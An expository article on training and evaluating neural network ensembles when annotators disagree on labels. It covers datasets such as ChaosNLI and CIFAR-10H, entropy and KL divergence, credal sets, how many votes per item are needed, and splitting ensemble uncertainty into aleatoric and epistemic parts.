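# Estimating uncertainty with neural network ensembles when annotators disagree, and evaluating the estimates

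## Annotator disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier assigns an item, such as a sentence or a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, called annotators, who often choose different labels for the same item. The usual practice is to keep only the label with the most votes. A growing number of researchers instead keep all the votes, train neural networks to predict how they split, and then try to measure how far each prediction can be trusted. For this last step they often use an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, called members, that all make a prediction for the same item. Where the members differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong about the split.

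Much of the data comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which annotators judge how one short text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. One item in the dataset ChaosNLI has the premise "What changed?" and the hypothesis "Nothing changed." Of 100 annotators, 4 chose entailment, 76 neutral and 20 contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, explain the split by presupposition. Someone who asks what changed assumes that something did, which the hypothesis contradicts. But the question doesn't explicitly assert that anything changed, so an annotator can equally judge that the premise leaves the matter open.

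Dividing the votes by 100 gives the distribution (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) over entailment, neutral and contradiction. This estimates the item's annotator distribution, which is the share of annotators who would give each label. Neutral has the most votes, so it is the majority label. In the older dataset that supplied the item, only five people had labelled it. Three chose contradiction and two chose neutral, so the official answer was contradiction.

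### Three datasets with many votes per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by relabelling parts of existing English datasets. They collected 100 annotations for each of 4,645 items from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test on easy items. Of the items, 3,113 come from SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI datasets whose development sets already had five votes per item. For these, workers chose from three labels, worded in the instructions as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither". The other 1,532 items come from αNLI, a related task in which the annotator reads the beginning and the end of a very short story and picks the likelier of two accounts of what happened in between.

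Nie and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they took only the SNLI and MNLI items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, roughly 15 percent of each development set. ChaosNLI therefore over-represents hard items, and a figure measured on it does not carry over to NLI in general. With 100 votes, the majority label changed on 25 percent of the selected SNLI items and 32 percent of the selected MNLI items, or 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full development sets. Nie and colleagues relabelled the whole αNLI development set, so no such selection affects that part. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, a study of ensembles that predict sets of distributions, use only the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items and call those ChaosNLI for short. The dataset is still in use. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect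 of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven open reasoning models against its 100-vote distributions.

People disagree on these items for different reasons. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted a sample of MNLI items by ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped under the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the guidelines, and the habits of annotators. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Annotators had to judge how likely it was that Sir James also thought it absurd, and the votes were 63 for entailment, 35 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. In another, the premise says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis says that her husband did. The two conflict only if both sentences are about the same Prime Minister, and the guidelines leave open whether to assume this. The votes were 24 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction.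 Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible variation of this sort, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention.

CIFAR-10H records many people's labels for each image, as ChaosNLI does for sentences. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Each image received about 51 judgments. The low resolution of the images, 32 by 32 pixels, was useful because people make too few errors on sharp photographs for their votes to reveal much. Peterson and colleagues wanted the whole distribution of votes because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has probably learned more than one that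 mistakes it for a truck.

The third dataset, QualityMRI, has 310 magnetic resonance images and two labels. Radiologists graded the quality of each image from 1 to 5. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) added the images to a benchmark of ten datasets and converted each grade into four yes-or-no votes. They report about 100 votes per image, but these come from only about 24 to 31 radiologists.

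### Measuring a split, and the distance between two

Entropy reduces a distribution to one number for how divided the votes are. For probabilities p₁ to p_K over K labels it is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

with the result in bits. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the opening item the three terms are 0.186, 0.301 and 0.464, which add up to 0.95 bits. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split has the largest value possible with three labels, log₂ 3 or 1.585 bits.

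Entropy ignores which label got which share, so comparing a prediction with the annotators takes a measure of distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Suppose a network predicts (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) for the opening item. The differences are 0.06, 0.16 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.16. For the prediction to be exact, 16 of the 100 annotators would have to change their votes. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

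Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the same differences by ratio:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

Here p is the annotator distribution and q is the prediction. The divergence in the example is 0.09 bits. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q gives 0.10 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if the prediction assigns zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose.

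The two measures can rank predictions differently, as four candidates for the opening item show.

| Candidate (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Total variation distance | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate prediction (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Confident prediction (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Uniform guess (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| The original five votes (0, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.40 | infinite |

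The moderate and the confident prediction both put neutral first, so their accuracy against the majority label is the same. The confident prediction does much better than the uniform guess on total variation distance but slightly worse on KL divergence, almost entirely because it gave 1 percent to a label that 20 annotators chose. This happens with real networks too. Nie and colleagues tested nine language models of the time on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, and all nine had a higher average KL divergence from the annotators than a uniform guess. Their main measure was Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. It is symmetric and stays finite when a probability is zero.

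### The probability triangle

With three labels, every possible distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for unanimous votes, one per label, and the centre for an even three-way split. If the triangle has height 1, the probability of a label equals the distance from the point to the side opposite that label's corner. The opening item lies 0.76 from the side that joins entailment and contradiction, and only 0.04 from the side that joins neutral and contradiction. It therefore sits almost on the latter side, about a fifth of the way from the neutral corner towards the contradiction corner. (With more labels the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure, the probability simplex, which works in the same way.)

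The position of the point shows how the annotators disagree, but a single predicted point doesn't show how well founded the prediction is. A network might predict the centre of the triangle because it has learned from many similar items that people split evenly on them, or because it has learned nothing relevant. One way to separate the two cases is to predict a region, which would be a small patch around the centre in the first case and the whole triangle in the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this picture for three states of knowledge about a distribution: a single point for precise knowledge, a region for incomplete knowledge, and the full triangle for complete ignorance.

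Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true label distribution. For annotated data, it is mainly the annotators' disagreement. If we knew that the opening item's distribution was exactly (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) and had to guess the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, our best guess would be neutral, and it would still be wrong 24 percent of the time. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about the true distribution. More data could reduce it, which would shrink the region of the triangle where the true distribution might lie.

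Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but when it comes from annotator disagreement, it is irreducible only for a given task and pool of annotators. New guidelines that settled whether the two sentences about Nur Jahan's family concern the same Prime Minister would presumably move many of the 100 votes, and the true point with them. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) offers some evidence for this. Annotators in ChaosNLI split between neutral and contradiction more often than between any other pair of labels. When it was clear that premise and hypothesis referred to the same thing, they agreed more on that choice but less on the choice between entailment and neutral. More training data of the same kind would not change either result, and this is the sense of "irreducible" that matters for a model.

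An ensemble gives a rough way to see both kinds of uncertainty, because each member's prediction is a separate point in the triangle. Suppose all three members of one ensemble predict the centre, while the three members of another each predict a different corner. The averaged prediction, which is the mean of the members' distributions, is the centre in both cases. In the first ensemble, every member predicts that annotators split evenly. In the second, every member predicts a unanimous vote, but each for a different label. This spread of the points is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and averaging removes it. The sign is imperfect, since members trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

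A credal set keeps the spread of the ensemble members' predictions. It is a set of probability distributions over the labels, all treated as plausible for one item, and it forms a region of the triangle. Researchers usually require the set to be closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of two distributions in the set. Suppose two members predict (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) and (0.07, 0.55, 0.38) for the opening item. The smallest convex set that holds both is the line segment between them. The annotators' distribution, (0.04, 0.76, 0.20), lies on this segment, so the set contains it even though neither member predicted it. There are several ways to build a set from the members' predictions, and they give sets of different sizes.

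The main alternative, from Bayesian statistics, is to spread a probability distribution over the triangle, with more weight where the true point is more likely to be. This gives more information than a plain region, but it requires a prior, a weighting chosen before seeing any data. Löhr and colleagues point out that the choice of prior can strongly influence the result. Even equal weights are an assumption. A credal set only separates plausible distributions from implausible ones, which suits cases of real ignorance but does not rank the distributions inside the set.

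When a model predicts a region, the amount of aleatoric uncertainty is also uncertain. Entropy is 0.54 bits at one end of the segment above and 1.27 bits at the other, and it takes every value in between along the segment. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) proposes reporting this whole range instead of a single value, and using its two endpoints when a later step needs a summary.

### How much the annotators disagree in each dataset

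Löhr and colleagues report the average entropy of the annotator distributions in their three test sets without naming a unit, but it must be bits. Their figure for QualityMRI is 0.782, and entropy with two labels cannot exceed 0.693 nats, which equals 1 bit.

| Dataset | Labels | Average entropy (bits) | Largest possible (bits) | Average as share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 0.932 | 1.585 | 59% |
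| CIFAR-10H | 10 | 0.223 | 3.322 | 7% |
| QualityMRI | 2 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 78% |

The ChaosNLI value is consistent with the original data. The KL divergence of a uniform guess from the annotators' distribution equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so the average entropies can be calculated from the scores that Nie and colleagues list for such a guess. The averages are 0.80 bits for the SNLI items, which agrees with a figure they state directly, and 1.07 bits for the MNLI items, giving 0.94 bits overall. In a pilot, they had also collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI items whose five original annotators were unanimous, and the average entropy of those items was 0.31 bits. Much of ChaosNLI's entropy therefore comes from how they selected the items. They did not select items this way for αNLI, where annotators were either almost unanimous or close to evenly split on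 most items.

By contrast, annotators mostly agree on CIFAR-10H. Schmarje and colleagues found that, on average, 95 percent of an image's votes go to the majority label. The disagreement is concentrated in a minority of images, where it can be extreme. For example, only 4 percent of annotators called one image a cat, although its CIFAR-10 label is "cat".

Part of the entropy in QualityMRI, which looks like the most contested of the three datasets, comes from the conversion of grades into votes. Radiologists do disagree about image quality. In *Interobserver variability in quality assessment of magnetic resonance images*, the source of 70 of the images, Obuchowicz, Oszust and Piorkowski (2020) had 31 radiologists grade each image. They measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and more than half of the radiologists gave the same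 grade on only 19 images. But the conversion adds entropy even when radiologists agree. Schmarje and colleagues turned a grade of 1 into four votes for "0", and a grade of 2 into three votes for "0" and one for "1". An image that every radiologist graded 2 would therefore have the distribution (0.75, 0.25) and an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is above the average for the dataset.

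## Collecting enough labels to know how annotators disagree

An annotator distribution describes a whole population of annotators, but a dataset contains votes from only a sample of them. Suppose a share p of the population would choose a given label, and n randomly chosen people vote independently. The share observed among their votes then has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of

√(p(1−p)/n)

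The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.22 with 5 votes, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many votes. If exactly half the population would choose a label, its share of the votes falls between 0.40 and 0.60 in about 95 percent of samples of 100 votes. With 20 votes, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Suppose the 100-vote shares for the "Nothing changed" item, (0.04, 0.76, 0.20), are exactly right. Five votes would then include no contradiction votes 33 percent of the time and no entailment votes 82 percent of the time. At least three of the five would be for contradiction about 6 percent of the time, and such a majority gave the item its original official label. Such flukes are probably more common in ChaosNLI than in other NLI data, because Nie and colleagues selected the SNLI and MNLI items by how their first five votes had split.

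Sampling error is a bigger problem in testing than in training. A network that learns from thousands of items can average out label shares that are too high on one item and too low on another. In a test, the errors don't cancel this way. With K labels and n votes per item, sampling error adds about (K − 1)/(2n) nats to the average KL divergence, even for a perfect prediction. For three labels, that is 0.2 nats with 5 votes, 0.05 with 20 and 0.01 with 100, though the approximation is rough when a label is rare. Sampling error can also put an item's observed distribution outside a credal set that contains the true one, which distorts measured coverage (the share of items whose distribution lies inside the set).

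Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that using fewer human votes per item can change a result. They had 32 language models label 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and measured how varied the models' errors were. For the same model answers, the measure was 4.24 using all 100 human votes per item and 3.35 using 5 of them.

### How many votes a model needs for training

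Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much a model gains from additional votes. Kohli divided the SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI into 2,179 for training, 467 for deciding when to stop training and 467 for testing. For each training item, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the votes and trained a small language model to predict the share each label received. These shares are called soft labels. For comparison, Kohli also trained the same model on majority labels alone. The experiment was repeated with five random starts of the model and five draws of the votes.

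KL divergence measured how far the predictions were from the 100-vote distributions of the test items. Entropy correlation, the correlation across items between the entropy of the prediction and the entropy of the votes, measured whether the model was more uncertain about items that divided people more. Compared with training on majority labels, training on all 100 votes reduced KL divergence by 42 percent and raised entropy correlation from 0.48 to 0.65. The table shows how much of each gain remained with fewer votes.

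| Votes per training item | ChaosNLI: KL divergence | ChaosNLI: entropy correlation | DICES-990: KL divergence | DICES-990: entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

On ChaosNLI, the match in distribution levelled off at about 10 votes. The ranking of items needed more votes. Two of the five random starts first passed 90 percent of the gain at 20 votes, and the other three at 50.

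The last two columns come from DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations that at least 58 people each rated as safe or unsafe. Entropy correlation lagged there too. Kohli calls this check exploratory because the datasets differ in many ways. DICES-990 has fewer items, it has two labels instead of three, and most raters chose "unsafe" for 83.5 percent of its conversations.

Kohli attributes the lag to the less popular labels, but they can't be the whole explanation. KL divergence depends mostly on the majority label's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on how the remaining votes divide. Small samples do give poor estimates of entropy. The entropy of 3 votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with that of all 100, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes. But the lag also appears on DICES-990, which has only two labels, so the majority share completely determines the entropy.

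Another of Kohli's results suggests a simpler reason. A model trained on majority labels tends to be overconfident, so making all its predictions less extreme brings them closer to the annotators. Label smoothing does this without extra votes by spreading a fixed part of every training target evenly over the labels. At its best setting, it achieved 57 percent of the KL gain from 100 votes but did not improve entropy correlation. Three votes per item are probably enough for a model to learn that people often disagree. To learn which items they disagree about, it needs more reliable information on each item than three votes give. If people split evenly between two labels, three votes will still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

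These thresholds apply only to training, since Kohli kept all 100 votes on items outside the training set. In a separate experiment, Kohli trained on 80 of the votes and tested against the remaining 20. Average KL divergence was 0.171, compared with 0.136 when the model trained and tested on all 100. If these figures are in nats, as is usual for a training loss, testing against 20 votes instead of 100 would by itself raise the divergence by about 0.04, so the model itself had probably hardly changed.

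### Separating interpretations from mistakes

More votes reduce sampling error but do not remove mistakes. If 5 percent of annotators clicked at random, each of three labels would get almost 2 percent of the votes from those clicks, however many people took part. The four entailment votes on the "Nothing changed" item could reflect a rare reading or a few mistakes, and we cannot tell which from the counts alone.

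Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to tell annotation errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators with a background in computational linguistics labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label on an item counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it judged that their own explanation made sense.

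In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation for that label. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four accepted this explanation. The fourth chose contradiction but later rejected that label, so it counts as an error, although two of the others found it reasonable.

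Annotators upheld 89 percent of their own pairs. With each label counted once per item, the number of labels fell from 878 to 749, so 15 percent were errors. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement was genuine. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) gives counts for 333 of the items that had received more than one label, and 117 of these (35 percent) had at least one label that was an error.

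Removing the labels with the fewest votes from a dataset would discard many valid labels along with the errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by their votes in ChaosNLI, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. When they ranked the labels by how often the other three annotators had approved their explanations, 47 of the 100 least approved were errors.

Methods that assume a single true label can do more harm. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard tool from 1979, jointly estimates each item's true label and each annotator's error rates. When Kohli applied it to DICES-990, it assigned more than 99 percent probability to one label for 92 percent of the conversations, treating nearly all the disagreement as error.

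Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that allows for both possibilities. In their model, a label depends on how difficult the item is, on the annotator's lasting tendencies, on momentary lapses such as those caused by fatigue, and on the annotator's own interpretation of the item. They applied the framework to the second round of VariErr, modelling the log-odds that a judge upholds a label as

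constant + author effect + judge effect + item effect + author–judge pair effect

where the author is the person who gave the label. If annotators share one truth and differ only because some items are hard, the item effect should dominate. If they hold different but stable interpretations, the author and pair effects should dominate, because some people would regularly accept each other's reasoning and others would not.

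The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to the case of individual interpretations. The evidence is weak by their own criterion, because the item effect is much larger than the pair and author effects. The large judge effect may only mean that some people approve explanations more readily than others. Only four annotators took part, and the 16 pairs include each person judging their own work. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may regularly agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences.

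Their analysis also shows a weakness in VariErr's definition of an error. Annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels, while the rejection rate hardly varied between items, so the measured error rate depends partly on how self-critical the annotators are.

### When annotators come from different groups

The standard error formula assumes all votes on an item are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size rate chatbot replies. Ninety percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second consider reply A unsafe, while half of each group considers reply B unsafe. Both replies have the pooled distribution (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit.

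Someone who knows a rater's group can predict that rater's vote on reply A correctly 90 percent of the time but can only guess on reply B, a difference the pooled votes don't show. Within each group, the entropy for reply A is 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits of the pooled entropy come from not knowing the rater's group.

The pooled share for reply A also depends on who takes part. If 70 percent of the raters come from the first group, the expected share for "unsafe" is 0.66. If 30 percent do, it is 0.34, and the majority label changes. Both shares are 0.16 away from the 0.50 expected with equal groups. With 100 votes, that shift is more than three times the standard error, and more votes from the same pool would not reduce it. If the same people rate every item, the bias recurs wherever the groups differ, so averaging over items does not remove it. Recruiting 50 people from each group would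 prevent the shift and lower the standard error for reply A from 0.05 to 0.03.

Checking for such groups requires a record of who cast each vote. ChaosNLI provides only vote totals per item, so users cannot divide its annotators into groups, but DICES-990 identifies its raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which estimates how much of the polarization in a dataset is due to groups of annotators, finds little improvement in reliability beyond 20 annotators per item. Twenty is still a small number for judging a single item, because with ten people in each of two groups, the difference between their vote shares has a standard error of up to 0.22.

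### What to do with only a few labels per item

Someone with a small budget can collect fewer votes per item for training than for testing. For example, 20,000 votes could be divided into five votes on each of 2,000 training items and 50 votes on each of 200 test items. The best division is unknown, since Kohli varied only the number of votes on a fixed set of items.

*More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting more votes on fewer items. They fitted a model of how people vote to resampled data from the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. With 5,000 votes in total, 50 items with 100 votes each gave estimates that were imprecise but about right on average, while 1,000 items with five votes each gave unstable ones. With 1,000 items, the estimates were already fairly stable at 25 votes each, and going beyond 50 helped little. However, their model ignores the text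 and has only eight free parameters, whereas a network that has to learn from sentences needs far more than 50 items.

A small correction to the counts costs nothing. Instead of dividing the votes for a label by n, one can add a pseudo-count a to every label:

(votes for the label + a) / (n + K·a)

Adding a = 1/K to each label's count changes the shares from the original five votes on the "Nothing changed" item from (0, 0.40, 0.60) to (0.06, 0.39, 0.56). The majority label is still wrong, but the KL divergence from the 100-vote distribution falls from infinity to 0.42 bits. In Kohli's experiments with one random start, 10 votes with this correction gave 99 percent of the possible gain in KL divergence and 87 percent of the possible gain in entropy correlation. With three votes, the correction made almost no difference to KL divergence, and a pseudo-count of 1 made it clearly worse.

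Language models are a weak substitute for human votes. Li and colleagues found that the combined labels of 32 models matched the 100-vote distributions about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human votes would, depending on the dataset. Because the models make many of the same errors, adding more similar models would raise this to an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 votes at most.

Another option is to collect extra votes only for the items where they seem most useful. *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) mentions earlier work that chose these items by comparing the model's entropy with the annotators'. This suits training data better than test data, because items chosen for their difficulty, like those in ChaosNLI, don't represent the task as a whole.

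If labeling mistakes are the main concern, a few trained annotators who explain and review their labels may be more useful than a crowd. VariErr took each of its four annotators about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four. Even with a single vote per item, pooling votes over many items can show whether a model's probabilities are right on average, but not whether the model predicts the split among annotators correctly for any one item.

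## Training an ensemble on labels that disagree

A network can learn from the majority label, one vote drawn at random, the soft label, or each annotator's votes separately. The choice of target determines what each ensemble member predicts, and therefore what a difference between members means.

### What a network learns from each target

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. If a network predicts the distribution q and the training label is y, the loss is −log q_y, which is small when the network gave that label a high probability. Suppose each label is the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, so that it follows the annotator distribution p. The average loss is then

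E[−log q_y] = −Σ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Training cannot change H(p), the entropy of the votes, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when q equals p. The best prediction is therefore the annotator distribution, even though the network is trained only on single labels. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) prove this for labels from individual annotators in *Distributed NLI*. The middle expression is also the loss for a soft label, so single labels and soft labels have the same optimum.

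Training on majority labels instead of all the votes changes which prediction minimizes the loss. The "Nothing changed" item has vote shares of (0.04, 0.76, 0.20). A prediction that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.95 bits per vote, and the overconfident prediction (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) has a loss of 1.62 bits. If the only label is the majority label, neutral, the losses are 0.40 and 0.03 bits respectively, so training pushes the predicted probability of neutral towards 1.

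Collecting more votes per item makes the majority label more reliable, but it also moves the training target further from the actual split among annotators. For example, a network might be trained on a large group of items that it cannot tell apart, where 60 percent of annotators would label each item entailment and 40 percent neutral. With one vote per item, the best prediction for entailment is 0.60. With five votes, entailment is the majority label on 68 percent of the items, so the best prediction is 0.68. With 100 votes, it is about 0.97.

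In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared these targets on CIFAR-10H. They trained image classifiers from scratch on 80 percent of its 10,000 images and tested them on the rest, with ten random starts. For sampled labels, they drew a new vote for each image in every epoch (pass through the training data). The loss in the table is the cross-entropy between the full annotator distribution and the prediction. Even a perfect prediction would score about 0.15 nats, the average entropy of the votes.

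| Training target | Loss against annotators | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Majority label with label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Sampled label | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |

The targets differ clearly in loss but hardly in accuracy. Sampled and soft labels gave nearly the same result, as expected from the derivation. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the annotator distributions among the images, accuracy fell to 12 percent, so the benefit depends on matching each image with its own votes, not on noisy labels in general.

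New annotations can also change an item's majority label, which confounds such comparisons. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) therefore separates the accuracy gains due to better majority labels from those due to soft labels. On items where people disagree, training on soft labels gave a lower KL divergence from the votes than training on the original labels or on synthetic targets.

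A finite network does not necessarily learn the optimum. For example, it can memorise a vote that it sees repeatedly for the same image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this by keeping each sampled label for several epochs before drawing another. The loss rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.605 with one every 10 epochs, and to 0.669 with one every 50, or only four draws in all of training.

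With few votes per image, individual votes may work better than soft labels. Given five votes, soft labels had a loss of 0.586 and sampled labels 0.560. Given ten, the losses were 0.579 and 0.549, and cycling through the actual votes in a fixed order gave 0.537. The advantage was larger on images whose few votes misrepresented the full distribution, perhaps because labels that change during training keep the network from fitting a wrong target too closely. But each setting was run from only five random starts, and soft labels did worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), so chance variation is about as large as the advantage.

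### Splitting the uncertainty of a deep ensemble

The members of a deep ensemble are networks with the same architecture and training data. Each starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different order. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes five members as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. The survey attributes the method's success to networks with different starting weights settling on distinct solutions, which fit the training data about equally well but can disagree on new items.

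Let p̄ be the averaged prediction of M members p₁ to p_M. Its entropy has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The first part is the mean entropy of the members' predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average divergence of those predictions from their average, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It equals the mutual information between the label and the member, which is how much knowing which member produced the label would reduce our uncertainty about the label.

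The two parts of the averaged prediction's entropy show whether an ensemble's members agree or conflict. The average alone is not enough, as the probability triangle showed. In the table, the first two ensembles have the same average, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third row uses the pair of predictions for the "Nothing changed" item from the earlier discussion of credal sets. All values are in bits.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
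|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) and (0.07, 0.55, 0.38) | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

In the first row, all the uncertainty is in the members' mean entropy, which suggests that the annotators disagree. In the second, all of it is mutual information, which suggests that the ensemble has not learned how annotators would label the input, and they might be unanimous.

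The spread of an ensemble's members is a misleading forecast of human disagreement. All members learn from the same votes, and each should predict how the whole population divides. With enough data, they would all arrive at the same distribution and their spread would vanish, while the annotators would disagree as much as before. It is therefore misleading to treat the members as a panel of people. Zhou and colleagues draw this analogy when they compare drawing a network at random to drawing a person from a population, with random starting weights in the role of personal experience. Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) similarly suggest in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* that ensembles reflect different views and interpretations of the data.

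The spread can still correlate with human disagreement. Contested items tend to be harder to learn, and if the training labels on similar items conflict, small differences between members can lead to different predictions. But members may also differ widely on an unusual item that every annotator would label the same way, and agree closely on an item they have correctly learned is divisive. The members' mean entropy, instead, should follow the annotators' disagreement.

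That requires the members' probabilities to be roughly right. If every member learned from majority labels and predicts (1, 0, 0), both parts of the entropy are zero, no matter how much the annotators disagree.

Gillis and Trappenberg relay the criticism that mutual information can stay low when members make spread-out but clearly different predictions. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a total variation distance of 0.3, as do (1, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), but the mutual information is 0.10 bits for the first pair and 0.17 bits for the second. Mutual information therefore gives less weight to the same difference in vote shares on contested items, where good predictions are spread out. The survey discusses measures that compare members in pairs, and a credal set avoids the problem by keeping the predictions themselves.

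### When each member learns from one annotator

If each ensemble member learns from a different annotator's labels, the spread between members does represent the spread between annotators. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tried this on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators marked for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The researchers trained a separate language model on each annotator's labels and took the majority of the 18 predictions. They compared this ensemble with a single model trained on majority labels, and with two designs that need less computation because all annotators share most of one network. The "multi-label" design has one output layer with a value for each annotator, while the "multi-task" design has a separate head for each.

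The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual votes | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, majority labels | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| One model per annotator | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
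| Shared network, multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The ensemble was worst at predicting majority labels, probably because each member saw only the posts that its annotator had labelled. Sharing a network removes this limitation, and the multi-task version did better than the single model.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then correlated the variance of the predicted votes with the variance of the real ones. All three designs that modelled annotators had higher correlations than the single model's confidence did. The ensemble's was the highest by a small margin, despite its low F1 score. Another model, trained to predict the disagreement directly, had a correlation of 0.47, similar to those of the two shared networks. With three votes on a post, the observed variance can take only two values, so even a perfect model could not have reached a correlation close to 1.

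Results on a second dataset, GoEmotions, showed that the method depends on having enough labels from each person. In this dataset, 82 annotators labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, and some never used a particular emotion label in the training set. The multi-task model did better than the single model on two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who each provided more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

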